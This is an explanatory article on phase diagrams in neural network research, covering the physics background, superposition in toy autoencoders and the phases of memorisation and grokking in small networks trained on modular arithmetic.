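# Phase diagrams in interpretability and the study of neural network training

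## What is a phase diagram, and how is one drawn for a neural network?

A phase diagram maps which conditions produce which kinds of behaviour in a system. In the familiar diagram for water, temperature runs along one axis and pressure along the other, and lines divide the plane into regions of ice, liquid and vapour. Neural networks also behave differently under different training conditions, and two papers present phase diagrams for very small ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) maps how a network stores the properties of its input, which is a question in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni et al., 2022) maps when a network merely memorises its examples and when it learns the rule behind them. Both papers borrow words from physics, where some of those words have stricter meanings.

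### A magnet

Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, explains the vocabulary with a simplified magnet. Each atom carries a "spin" that points either up or down. Neighbouring spins tend to line up, and heat tends to scramble them. An experimenter can set the temperature and the strength of an outside magnetic field. These are the control parameters, and they form the axes of the diagram. A phase is a region of the diagram in which the system's behaviour is qualitatively the same, and a boundary is the line where one phase gives way to another. The order parameter is a measured quantity whose value distinguishes the phases. In the magnet it is the magnetisation, the average direction of the spins, which is +1 if all point up, −1 if all point down, and 0 if they cancel.

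At low temperature the spins stay aligned even with no outside field. When the field changes from slightly negative to slightly positive, the magnetisation jumps from a negative value to a positive one, which is a first-order transition. The jump shrinks as the temperature rises and disappears at the critical point. If the magnet is cooled through that point with the field at zero, the magnetisation grows from zero without a jump, but its curve has a sharp corner at the critical temperature. This is a continuous transition. Above the critical temperature, changing the field from negative to positive changes the magnetisation smoothly, however large the magnet is, and this kind of change is called a crossover.

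### Why a sharp boundary needs an infinite system

Strictly speaking, no finite magnet has a phase transition. Statistical mechanics gives each arrangement *c* of the spins a weight exp(−*E*(*c*)/*T*), where *E* is the energy of the arrangement and *T* is the temperature. The magnetisation and other bulk properties follow from the free energy *F* = −*T* ln *Z*, where *Z* is the sum of these weights. A finite magnet has finitely many arrangements, so *Z* is a finite sum of exponentials. Such a sum is positive and smooth, so its logarithm is also smooth, and no property derived from it can jump. Only an infinite sum can produce a jump or a corner. Physicists took some time to settle this point. Kadanoff repeats a story that the audience at a 1937 meeting could not agree whether *Z* could account for a sharp transition, and that the chairman put the question to a vote.

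In a finite system, the change is instead steep but smooth. If *N* spins are coupled so strongly that they always point the same way, their average magnetisation is tanh(*Nh*), where *h* is the field measured in units of the temperature. At *h* = 0.01, the magnetisation is 0.01 for a single spin, 0.76 for a hundred locked spins, and almost exactly 1 for a thousand. An ordinary magnet has so many spins that the change happens over a range of *h* too narrow to measure.

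Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, explain more generally why size sharpens a first-order transition. In a system of size *d*, the probability of finding the order parameter at a value Φ behaves like exp(−*d·S*(Φ)), where *S* does not grow with *d*. Suppose *S* has two minima, one lower than the other by 0.01. With *d* = 100, the lower minimum is favoured by less than three to one, and the system visits both. With *d* = 10,000, the odds are about 10⁴³ to one. Changing a control parameter can make the other minimum the lower one, and a large system then switches to it almost at once.

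Physicists test whether a transition is genuine by repeating the measurement at several system sizes and checking whether the change keeps sharpening, a method called finite-size scaling. *Do Hopfield Networks Dream of Stored Patterns?* (2026) applies it to a network that stores memories. The fall from good recall to noise steepened as the network grew, and the curves for different sizes crossed at nearly the same point, as expected for a genuine transition. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) applies the same test to networks that learn arithmetic.

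### Diagrams of learning before 2022

Physicists were drawing phase diagrams for neural networks decades before the two papers of 2022. Rubin and colleagues cite examples from 1988, 1990 and 1992, and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes a review by Kinzel as one of the first systematic treatments. Much of this work concerned the Hopfield network, which closely resembles a magnet. Its units take the values +1 and −1, like spins, and the connections between them give each stored pattern a low energy, so a network that starts near a stored pattern settles into it. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (Thériault, 2026) recounts the classic result that recall is accurate up to about 0.14 random patterns per unit, or about 140 patterns for a thousand units.

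A second family of diagrams describes learning itself. In the teacher-student setting, one network (the teacher) holds a known pattern and generates examples from it, and a second network (the student) is trained to recover the pattern from the examples alone. Thériault reproduces a diagram from earlier work for the simplest Hopfield case, with one pattern and the same temperature for teacher and student. Its axes are the amount of data, counted as examples per unit, and the temperature, which here is the level of noise in the examples. Two order parameters distinguish the phases: the overlap *r* between the teacher's pattern and the examples, and the overlap *m* between the teacher's pattern and the student's.

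- At low temperature each example resembles the pattern (*r* > 0), and the student recovers it perfectly (*m* = 1).
- In a middle region no single example resembles the pattern (*r* = 0), but the student can still piece it together imperfectly from many of them (0 < *m* < 1).
- At high temperature with too little data, the student learns nothing about the pattern (*m* = 0).

The middle region would be hard to guess from either axis alone. Theorists work out diagrams like this in the limit of infinitely many units, so the boundaries are phase transitions in the strict sense, but they can only do this for models simple enough to solve.

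### Training a network

The newer diagrams mostly come from experiments, and reading them requires a few machine learning terms. A network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and training lowers it in many small steps. In the simplest version, each step replaces a weight *w* by *w* − *η*(*g* + *λw*), where *g* is the slope of the loss with respect to *w*. The learning rate *η* sets the size of the step. The weight decay *λ* pulls every weight towards zero, which discourages solutions that need large weights. The hidden dimension, or width, is the number of values in the network's internal layer. A random seed fixes the random parts of a run, such as the initial weights. Researchers train the network on some of the examples, the training data, and use the rest, the validation data, to test whether it has learned anything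 beyond the examples it was shown.

Most of the diagrams discussed here concern two phenomena, superposition and grokking. In superposition, a network stores more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. In grokking, a network generalises to unseen data long after it has fitted its training data.

### The recipe

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) contains an unusually fine-grained phase diagram that shows the steps well.

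1. Choose two controls. Theirs were the learning rate, from 0.1 to 100, and the weight decay, from 0.000005 to 0.002.
2. Fix everything else. Every run used the same small network, the same task (addition modulo 23, where sums wrap round to zero at 23), the same 368 training pairs and 161 held-out pairs, and 24,000 updates.
3. Choose a measurement and a rule that turns it into a label. They measured accuracy and set the bar at 90%. A run that ended above the bar on both sets of pairs counted as grokking, and one above it on the training pairs alone as memorisation. A run that had fitted the training pairs and then lost them counted as forgetting, and the remainder as no fitting.
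4. Sweep the grid, ideally with several seeds in each cell. They used 84 learning rates and 90 weight decays, which makes 7,560 runs, with one seed.
5. Colour each cell by its label.

Each of these choices affects the diagram. For example, two diagrams may use the same label for different regions. Liu and colleagues also set the threshold at 90%, but they used "grokking" only for runs in which validation accuracy reached it at least 1,000 steps after training accuracy did. They called runs that generalised sooner "comprehension". Under the rule of Pracher and colleagues, those runs would count as grokking too.

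The number of updates matters as much. In Pracher and colleagues' theory, when weight decay is weak, the learning rate at the boundary between memorisation and grokking is inversely proportional to the product of the weight decay and the number of updates. Their fitted curve gives a boundary learning rate of about 2.2 at a weight decay of 0.00005. According to the theory, doubling the number of updates would halve this to about 1.1. Part of the memorisation region therefore consists of runs that had not yet generalised when training stopped.

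A fixed training budget can also produce a spurious phase. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) included networks with 20 features and 20 hidden dimensions, where no features need to share a dimension. Yet the first sweep labelled roughly 8% of features as superposed when each was active in 5% of inputs, and 82% when each was active in 1%. Rare features take longer to learn because they appear in fewer inputs, and training had stopped too early. The error was noticed only because the correct result for those cells was already known.

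Papers handle random seeds differently. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each point, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reports ten seeds per setting in a sweep over three model sizes. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) used the same seed and initial weights for every cell for a given dataset. After two consecutive failures at one learning rate, the experimenters marked the remaining weight decays as failures without running them. A single seed gives a cleaner picture but doesn't show how far the boundary would move with another seed. Averaging can also mislead, because if half the runs in a cell find one solution and half find another, the average can look like a third solution that no network found.

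### Comparing losses instead

If a network is small enough, one can draw a phase diagram without training it, by writing down the plausible solutions, calculating the loss of each as a function of the controls, and colouring each point by the solution with the lowest loss. Boundaries lie where two solutions tie for the lowest loss. Elhage and colleagues did this alongside their experiments, and the next section works through the calculation. The result doesn't depend on random seeds or the number of training steps, but the diagram will omit any better solution that nobody thought of.

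On such a diagram the best solution jumps, even for a network with two features. This is consistent with the argument about finite systems, which assumed a temperature above zero, where every arrangement contributes to the sum. At zero temperature only the arrangement with the lowest energy counts, and the minimum of two smooth curves can have a sharp corner where they cross. Choosing the solution with the lowest loss also means taking a minimum, so it can produce the same kind of corner.

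Elhage and colleagues say they use "phase change" for any "discontinuous change", not in the technical sense, which requires infinite size. They still call the jump first-order, because the slope of the lowest loss is discontinuous there. Confusingly, they also use "crossover" for the crossing of two loss curves, which is nearly the opposite of what physicists mean by it. Theoretical work such as *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) still uses the strict sense, in which transitions are soft in any finite model and become sharp only as a particular combination of its parameters goes to infinity. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* cautions that deep learning training happens far from thermal equilibrium, so "phase transition" is often a metaphor.

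### Three kinds of diagram

A map made by comparing losses shows which solution is optimal at each setting, whether or not training finds it. The sweep described above shows what one training procedure reaches in a fixed number of steps. The two diagrams can differ, as they did for the undertrained networks with 20 features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, makes the same distinction for superposition.

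Phase diagrams of training outcomes can also come from theory. In *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026) analysed a linear student that learns from a linear teacher with unlimited data. Each step of size *ε* multiplies the student's error by 1 − *ε*. Below *ε* = 1 the error shrinks steadily, between 1 and 2 it changes sign at every step but still shrinks, and above 2 it grows without limit. Their full diagram plots step size against the spread of the initial weights, and they found boundaries of similar shape in nonlinear networks. They still had to decide how to label the phases, and they put everything above *ε* = 1 in a single "paramagnetic" phase, although training converges in part of it.

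A third kind of phase diagram has measured quantities on its axes instead of controls. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) places a model by two measurements of its internal representations: how well they distinguish one document from another, and how many dimensions the documents occupy. As text passes through the layers, the model traces a path across the diagram. The paths of trained models end in one region and those of untrained models in another, so one can tell them apart without reading any output. Because nobody can set these quantities directly, the diagram does not show which change to the training would move a model across the boundary.

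Golikov, Gusev and Yarotsky (2026), in *A Prism Hierarchy of Learning Regimes in Large Linear Autoencoders*, write that for learning dynamics with several jointly scaled settings there is "no established, canonical way to define a phase diagram". Solving a few convenient limits does not settle which of them count as separate phases, or whether others are missing. Golikov and colleagues propose expanding the average loss in powers of the training time, letting the settings (network width, amount of data and so on) grow together at chosen rates, and noting which terms come to dominate. Two choices of rates belong to the same phase if the same terms dominate at every order. For networks that compress and reconstruct their input linearly, this yields five basic regimes. One can apply the definition before solving for the training curves, but they do not claim that it captures every difference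 between those curves, and behaviour late in training may need a separate analysis.

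## When does a network store more features than it has dimensions?

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic and Harvard studied superposition in a network that compresses a list of *n* numbers into *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then has to restore the original list. Each number in the original list stands for one feature. It is zero with probability *S* and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The feature density, *q* = 1 − *S*, is the probability that a feature is active. A feature in a real vision network might be a floppy ear, but the features here are independent random numbers, so the researchers know exactly which features the network has to store.

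The network's output is *x′* = ReLU(*WᵀWx* + *b*). Each column *Wᵢ* of the matrix *W* represents feature *i* as a direction in the hidden layer. Multiplying by *W* compresses the input, and multiplying the result by *Wᵀ* estimates each feature by measuring how far the hidden values point along its direction. The biases *b* are adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the average of Σ *Iᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*)², where the importance *Iᵢ* sets how much an error on feature *i* counts.

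Giving a feature a direction lowers the loss because the network can then reconstruct the feature. But if two directions overlap, each feature disturbs the reading of the other, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Without the ReLU, interference prevents the network from lowering the loss further by storing more than *m* features, so the best network stores the *m* most important ones. With the ReLU, some interference causes no error. Suppose two features point in opposite directions and only one is active. The reading for the other is negative, and the ReLU turns it into zero, which is the correct value. Errors arise only when both features are active at once, which rarely happens if features are sparse.

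### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one hidden dimension. The first feature has importance 1 and the "extra" feature has relative importance *ρ*. Elhage and colleagues compared three ways to use the dimension: store only the first feature (*W* = [1, 0]), only the extra feature (*W* = [0, 1]), or both in opposite directions (*W* = [1, −1]), which they call the antipodal solution. With the biases at zero, the loss of each follows from the assumptions above.

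The square of an active feature averages 1/3, and the feature is active with probability *q*. Dropping the extra feature therefore costs *ρq*/3, and dropping the first costs *q*/3. The antipodal solution stores *x₁* − *x₂*. If only one feature is active, the network restores it perfectly. If both are active, it outputs the difference for the larger feature and zero for the smaller, so both outputs are too low by the smaller value. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, and both features are active with probability *q*², so the cost is (1 + *ρ*)*q*²/6. For *ρ* = 0.5 the numbers are:

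| Solution | Loss | At *q* = 0.2 | At *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the extra feature | *ρq*/3 | 0.033 | 0.150 |
| Drop the first feature | *q*/3 | 0.067 | 0.300 |
| Store both (antipodal) | (1 + *ρ*)*q*²/6 | 0.010 | 0.203 |

Superposition is the best option when *q* is below both 2*ρ*/(1 + *ρ*) and 2/(1 + *ρ*). The boundary is *q* = 2/3 for *ρ* = 0.5. It falls to about 0.18 for *ρ* = 0.1 or *ρ* = 10, because disturbing a feature to store one that matters a tenth as much is worthwhile only if the two rarely clash.

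At *ρ* = 0.5 and *q* = 2/3, the two lowest loss curves cross. The antipodal loss is rising at a rate of 1/3 there, and the loss from dropping the extra feature is rising at 1/6. Because these slopes differ, the minimum loss has a corner, which makes the change first-order. The extra feature's weight jumps from −1 to 0 at the same point.

### Biases and a fourth solution

Biases move the boundary because a network that drops a feature can use the bias to output the feature's average value instead of zero. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) derives a formula for this case, which gives a loss of *ρ*(*q*/3 − *q*²/4) for inputs between 0 and 1. If the antipodal solution is unchanged, the boundary at *ρ* = 0.5 drops from 0.67 to 0.44. Tuning the antipodal solution's weights and biases raises it again.

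Even with the biases fixed at zero, the list of three solutions is incomplete. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature loss exactly. McGrath found that when features are dense and both matter, the best weights are nearly equal, about 0.71 each. The network then stores the sum of the two features and outputs roughly their average for both, which McGrath called the "confused feature" regime. For two equally important features at *q* = 0.8, the loss is 0.107, about half the antipodal solution's 0.213.

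Gerraty (2023), in *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, calculated that the best solution for equally important features switches between these two at a sparsity of 0.418, or *q* ≈ 0.58. In the comparison of three solutions, superposition is best at every density below 1. So the jump is real, but that comparison gets both its position and the solution on the other side wrong. McGrath also found places where the best weights shift smoothly as the density changes, which would explain a blurry patch in the trained diagram near where its three regions meet.

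For that trained diagram, Elhage and colleagues varied the relative importance from 0.1 to 10 and the density from 1 to 0.01. They found the same three regions as in the calculation. McGrath and Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research each reproduced the diagram independently. Sachan added that it looks quite different when ReLU is replaced with other activation functions.

With three features in two dimensions, the extra feature can either share a dimension with one of the others or have its own while the other two share. By the same zero-bias arithmetic, the first arrangement gives a loss of (1 + *ρ*)*q*²/6 and the second *q*²/3, so the extra feature gets its own dimension whenever it is more important than the others, at any density below 1. In the one-dimensional case, it could have its own dimension only if the network dropped the other feature entirely. Elhage and colleagues did not consider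 spreading all three features around the plane, although such arrangements turned out to be common in larger networks.

### Polygons inside the superposition region

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, and divided the number of dimensions by the number of features learned. As features became sparser, this ratio fell unevenly, with plateaus at 1 and 1/2. At 1/2, the features had formed antipodal pairs.

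Elhage and colleagues then measured each feature's share of a dimension as *Dᵢ* = ‖*Wᵢ*‖² / Σⱼ(*Ŵᵢ*·*Wⱼ*)², where *Ŵᵢ* is *Wᵢ* scaled to length 1. The sum counts how many features occupy the same direction, so each member of an antipodal pair scores 1/2. The measured values clustered at fractions that each matched a shape: 3/4 for a tetrahedron (four features in three dimensions), 2/3 for a triangle, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism (eight features in three dimensions). A phase diagram with a single region for superposition does not distinguish these arrangements, which they compare to the many phases of ice, with their different crystal structures.

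One shape can also abruptly replace another. Five equally important features in two dimensions, each active in 5% of inputs, form a regular pentagon. When the experimenters made one feature rarer, the others moved towards it and the pentagon stretched. Past a certain point, the rare feature's weights went to zero and the other four features formed two antipodal pairs. The losses of the two shapes cross at that point, just as in the two-feature calculation. To find the crossing, the experimenters had to fit each network several times and keep the best result, because training in two dimensions often settled on a worse shape.

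### The amount of data as a control

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) treated the polygons as phases and used the number of training examples, *N*, as the control parameter. Their network had six features and two hidden dimensions, with exactly one feature active in each input. They replaced ordinary training with Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible set of weights instead of picking one. The probability depends on how well the weights fit the data and how plausible they were beforehand.

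A polygon's probability here depends on both its loss and how many nearby settings of the weights do equally well, because the probabilities of those settings add up. The local learning coefficient *λ* measures how precisely the weights must be specified. In the simple cases here, it is half the number of independent directions in which moving the weights raises the loss. Chen and colleagues compare phases by a free energy of approximately *NL* + *λ* log *N* + *c*, where *L* is the loss and *c* is a constant they estimate from the prior assumptions about the weights. The phase with the lowest free energy has the highest probability.

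The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and a *λ* of 7. The hexagon has a lower loss, 0.04819, but a *λ* of 8.5. The *λ* values differ by 1.5 because the network ignores the sixth feature in the pentagon, so that feature's two weights and bias can vary without affecting the loss, while the hexagon fixes all three numbers. The hexagon's lower loss therefore gives it an advantage of 0.02055*N*, against a penalty of 1.5 log *N* + 2.75. With 300 examples the advantage is 6.2 and the penalty is 11.3, so the pentagon is favoured. With 1,000 examples the advantage is 20.6 and the penalty is 13.1, so the hexagon is favoured. The two are equal at *N* ≈ 601, and when Chen and colleagues drew samples from the Bayesian distribution, the switch happened between 600 and 700. This agreement depends on the estimated constant, 2.75, without which the predicted switch would come at about 445.

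A Bayesian transition of this kind compares separate distributions for different amounts of data. A training-time transition happens within a single run, as the weights change while the data stay the same. In Chen and colleagues' runs, the loss levelled off at values matching known polygons and then dropped suddenly, for instance when the weights moved from a quadrilateral to a pentagon. They never saw a run go from the pentagon to the hexagon, although that was their clearest Bayesian transition. They conjecture that every training-time transition has a Bayesian counterpart. A Bayesian transition need not appear in training, since training may have no easy route between the two shapes.

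Neubauer and Assis reproduced these results and then made the inputs denser, using features that were either 0 or 1. The lowest-loss shape was a hexagon at densities up to about 0.04, a pentagon near 0.06 and a quadrilateral near 0.19, with pentagons and quadrilaterals roughly tied in between. Runs that started from a noisy quadrilateral seldom reached the hexagon, even at densities where it had the lowest loss, and often left some features stuck with no output. A diagram of training outcomes for these networks would therefore look quite different from one of optimal solutions.

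### Ten thousand features

Guo and colleagues scaled the same model up to *n* = 10,000 features, all equally important and, at first, equally frequent. In their main example, an average of Ē = 50 features were active in each input, a density of 0.005. They then varied the width *m*.

In narrow networks the features split into two groups, one with weight vectors of substantial length and one with vectors close to zero, although nothing in the data distinguished the features. As the width *m* grew, more features joined the first group until none were left out. Guo and colleagues call this full representation, and they call the regime in which some features are left out partial representation. They measure the effective number of features represented as *R* = (Σ*sᵢ*²)² / Σ*sᵢ*⁴, where *sᵢ* is the length of feature *i*'s vector. If *k* vectors have equal length and the rest are zero, *R* is exactly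 *k*. The order parameter is *R*/*n*, where *n* is the total number of features. It rises continuously with width and reaches 1 at a critical width *m\**. Superposition occurs on both sides of the transition, since *R* was always larger than *m*.

The critical width also comes from comparing two losses. Dropping a feature adds a loss proportional to its density, whatever the width. Representing it adds a loss from interference with the other active features, which grows with Ē and shrinks as the network gets wider. Guo and colleagues approximate that interference as random noise and find that the two losses become comparable at a width of order Ē log(*n*/Ē). With 10,000 features, doubling Ē from 50 to 100 should multiply the critical width by about 1.7. When they rescaled the widths by this formula, the measured transitions for different values of Ē fell close together. The same expression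 gives the number of measurements needed in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from few measurements.

Below the critical width, the loss comes mostly from dropped features, so it grows in proportion to Ē and depends only weakly on the width. Well above the critical width, the loss comes from interference, falls as 1/*m*, and grows roughly as Ē². When some features were more frequent than others, the network represented the frequent ones first. The network then had to be wider to represent every feature, but its loss was lower because the frequent features took up more of the space and had less interference.

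The transition is strictly sharp only in the limit where Ē and *m* are large and *n* is far larger. Trained networks are finite, so the evidence for a sharp change comes mainly from theory, along with a measured loss curve that bends near the predicted width.

### A jump and a continuous change

The two-feature diagram has a jump and the large one does not, but they measure different things. The two-feature diagram tracks a single feature, which is either stored or not. The large one tracks the fraction of 10,000 features that are stored, and adding or dropping one feature changes that fraction by only 0.0001. Below the critical width, individual features are still close to all-or-nothing, as the two separate groups of vector lengths show.

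The theory also explains why *R*/*n* has a corner. For a given width, Guo and colleagues calculate the loss for every possible *R*. In a narrow network, the loss is lowest at an *R* between *m* and *n*. As the network widens, this best *R* rises until it reaches *n*, then stops because there are no more features to add. In the two-feature case there is no intermediate number of features, so the best solution switches from one curve to another.

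A small network can also change gradually if single features can be partly represented. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, analysed a network that squares its hidden values and has to compute a weighted sum of squared features. It does best when a slightly larger share of a dimension would help every partly represented feature equally. Whether features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis, which measures how far rare, large values dominate and is high for sparse features. At a kurtosis of 3 or less, each feature gets a whole dimension or nothing. For six features with a kurtosis of 13 and three dimensions, the paper's formulas give one feature's share as its importance varies and the others stay at 1. That feature gets nothing below an importance of 0.25, a smoothly rising share between 0.25 and 2, and a whole dimension above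 2.

### Undertrained networks and networks with experts

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reports that increasing training from 1,500 to 8,000 steps removed the false superposition in the undertrained networks described earlier, which had 20 features and 20 dimensions. Every feature got its own dimension, and the loss fell to about zero.

The same audit found what looked like a new regime with 160 features in 20 dimensions, each active in 1% of inputs. Every feature scored about 0.08 of a dimension, low enough to count as dropped, yet the vectors were long, with an average squared length of 1.40. The scores are low partly because the formula omits the scaling of *Wᵢ* to length 1 that Elhage and colleagues used. Restoring that scaling multiplies the score by 1.40, to about 0.11, close to the 0.125 each feature would get if all 160 shared the space evenly. This looks much like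 Guo and colleagues' full representation on a small scale.

The sharp boundaries may also depend on having a single network. A mixture-of-experts model, a common design for large language models, contains several subnetworks called experts and a router that sends each input to only some of them. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) redrew the diagram for each expert, with one expert active per input, keeping the best of ten networks at each point. The boundaries were sharp with a single expert. With two or three, most became gradual, although one expert in a network with three features and one dimension per expert still showed a mostly abrupt, patchy change at sparsities between 0.5 and 0.7.

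Extra dimensions may explain some of this. Chaudhari and colleagues held the number of active dimensions fixed, so two one-dimensional experts have two dimensions between them, enough to store two features without sharing. In a separate experiment, they kept the total size equal by splitting 20 dimensions among up to 20 experts. Superposition still decreased as they added experts, and the undivided network had the lowest loss. But they gave all the features equal importance and tracked only the average number of features per dimension, so the experiment doesn't show whether the sharp boundaries would remain at equal total size.

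## When does a network memorise, and when does it generalise late?

For their diagrams of memorising and generalising, Liu and colleagues started with ordinary addition of the integers from 0 to 9. They counted 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as one example, which left 55 pairs. The network trained on some pairs and was tested on the rest.

Each integer *a* has an embedding *Eₐ*, a list of trainable numbers that represents it. In most experiments with this toy model, the list has only one number, so each integer has a position on a line. The network adds the two embeddings and passes the result to a decoder, a small network that produces the answer. The answers are either class labels or fixed random vectors, one for each sum, so they contain no information about 14 being close to 15.

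### How the network can answer an unseen sum

Suppose the network has learned that 6 + 8 is 14 but was never trained on 5 + 9. If *E₅* + *E₉* = *E₆* + *E₈*, the decoder receives the same input for both pairs, so it outputs 14 for both. Liu and colleagues call this arrangement a parallelogram, the shape the four embeddings form in two or more dimensions. A network can memorise its training pairs with almost any arrangement of embeddings, but it needs parallelograms to generalise in this way. Liu and colleagues predicted accuracy from the parallelograms alone, and their predictions closely matched the measured accuracy of networks with one-dimensional embeddings.

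Training can create parallelograms among the embeddings. If two training pairs have the same sum, the decoder has to give the same answer for both. If the decoder also gives different answers to different inputs, the two pairs must have equal embedding sums, which means their four embeddings form a parallelogram.

Adding two of these equations, *E₀* + *E₄* = *E₁* + *E₃* and *E₁* + *E₅* = *E₂* + *E₄*, gives *E₀* + *E₅* = *E₂* + *E₃*, so a network that has seen 0 + 5 can answer 2 + 3. For the integers 0 to 5, seven well-chosen pairs out of 21 force all six embeddings to be evenly spaced. (Liu and colleagues count eight, but their list includes 2 + 4 twice.) The network still needs at least one training example of each sum, because even spacing does not determine which label belongs to that sum.

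### A critical amount of data

With evenly spaced embeddings, only the starting point and the spacing can vary, so it takes eight independent equations to force ten embeddings into this pattern. A random training set of 16 pairs supplies about five equations on average, a set of 22 about eight, and a set of 28 nearly thirteen, although some of these equations follow from the others. This rough count puts the threshold near 22 of the 55 pairs, a training fraction of 0.4.

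Liu and colleagues calculated that the probability of a random training set forcing even spacing rises steeply at a training fraction of around 0.4. In trained networks, the number of steps needed to form 95% of the possible parallelograms also changed sharply there. The threshold depends on the task, and was about 0.5 for combining permutations of three objects.

To predict the delay, they replaced the real loss with an "effective loss" that depends only on the embeddings. It averages |*Eᵢ* + *Eⱼ* − *Eₘ* − *Eₙ*|² over the parallelograms that the training data require, then divides by the total squared size of the embeddings, so that shrinking all the embeddings does not lower the loss. Training on this loss splits the embeddings into independent patterns, each decaying as exp(−*λᵢt*). Two of the rates *λᵢ* are always zero, because the starting point and the spacing never need correcting.

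The third-smallest rate, *λ₃*, determines whether the network generalises and how long it takes. If *λ₃* is zero, the data allow arrangements that are not evenly spaced. If it is positive, the error that shrinks most slowly falls by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every 1/(*λ₃η*) steps, where *η* is the learning rate. Adding data raises *λ₃* on average, so the delay is longest just above the critical fraction. Trained networks followed this trend but did not match the exact times the theory predicts. Liu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the decoder, whose learning the theory leaves out.

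### Four phases on a grid

Liu and colleagues then fixed the training set at 45 of the 55 pairs, well above the critical fraction, and varied the training settings. They sorted the runs into four phases:

| Phase | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Validation accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
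| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

The critical fraction comes from a calculation, but the boundaries between these phases depend on the chosen cutoffs. The phase labels are also coarse here because, with only ten validation pairs, accuracy changes in steps of ten percentage points, so a single pair can change a run's phase.

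The first diagram varies the learning rates of the embeddings and the decoder, each from 0.00001 to 0.01. When the decoder learns quickly and the embeddings slowly, the network memorises. In Liu and colleagues' equations for a linear decoder, the embeddings move in proportion to the remaining error, so a fast decoder can remove the error before the embeddings have lined up. With fast embeddings and a very slow decoder, the network takes a long time to generalise. Comprehension occurs when the embeddings learn somewhat faster than the decoder.

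The other main diagrams fix the embeddings' learning rate at 0.001 and vary the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. A fast decoder with little weight decay memorises, because it can fit almost any arrangement of the embeddings. A fast decoder with strong weight decay cannot fit even the training pairs, a phase called confusion. Grokking lies between comprehension and memorisation for both addition and permutations. Liu and colleagues concluded that grokking is an undesirable result of badly chosen training settings. In further diagrams, larger batches and a smaller initial spread of the embeddings moved runs from grokking to comprehension.

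### A transformer and handwritten digits

Liu and colleagues repeated the exercise with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on addition modulo 53. Each embedding now had 256 numbers, and weight decay applied only to the decoder. Unlike in the toy model, a moderate amount of weight decay made the network generalise much sooner. They conjecture that a network with so much spare capacity must be steered towards simpler solutions. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, had a similar effect, and with enough of it the network generalised in under 1,000 steps and grokking disappeared.

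They also produced grokking on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by cutting the training set from 50,000 images to 1,000 and enlarging the initial weights, which makes it easier to fit the training images without generalising. They varied weight decay and the learning rate of the last layer, which serves as the decoder. In the resulting phase diagram, confusion appears where both are high and memorisation where both are low, with comprehension and grokking in between. They lowered the validation threshold to 60% for this diagram.

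### Memorising, or still learning?

Shabalin, Sadrtdinov and Shabalin (2023) tested these results in *[Re] "Towards Understanding Grokking"*. They wrote their own code, but had to ask the original researchers for settings missing from the paper, including the toy decoder's activation function and the MNIST batch size. They reproduced the toy diagrams and found similar behaviour on MNIST. When they tried a wider range of settings on MNIST, they found an additional area of memorisation. They also argued that the region originally labelled memorisation was grokking with an even longer delay.

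Pracher and colleagues' theory of networks trained with a squared-error loss distinguishes runs that need more time from runs that will never generalise. Weight decay prevents these networks from fitting their training data exactly. In the one-hidden-layer case, a fraction 2*λ*/(*Λ* + 2*λ*) of each component of the target remains unlearned after memorisation, where *λ* is the weight decay, suitably scaled, and *Λ* measures how easily the network can change its output in that component's direction. The unlearned fraction is 50% when *Λ* is 2*λ* and 1% when *Λ* is 198*λ*.

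The remaining error gradually strengthens the directions that the arithmetic rule uses, at a pace proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay. The waiting times of the grokking runs in the grid fitted this prediction. But above a certain weight decay, the useful directions stop growing before the network generalises, and further training does not help. Pracher and colleagues fitted the constants in their curves to the observed boundaries, so the match is evidence for the predicted shapes of the boundaries but not for their exact positions.

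Kataria (2026) interprets a similar boundary differently in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*. Kataria trained networks on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, and counted a run as grokking if it reached 95% test accuracy within 150,000 steps. Fewer than 60% of runs grokked at a weight decay of 0.1, compared with nearly all at 1.0 and above. Kataria conjectures that memorisation is stable below a critical weight decay of about 1.0, and that the network cannot escape it.

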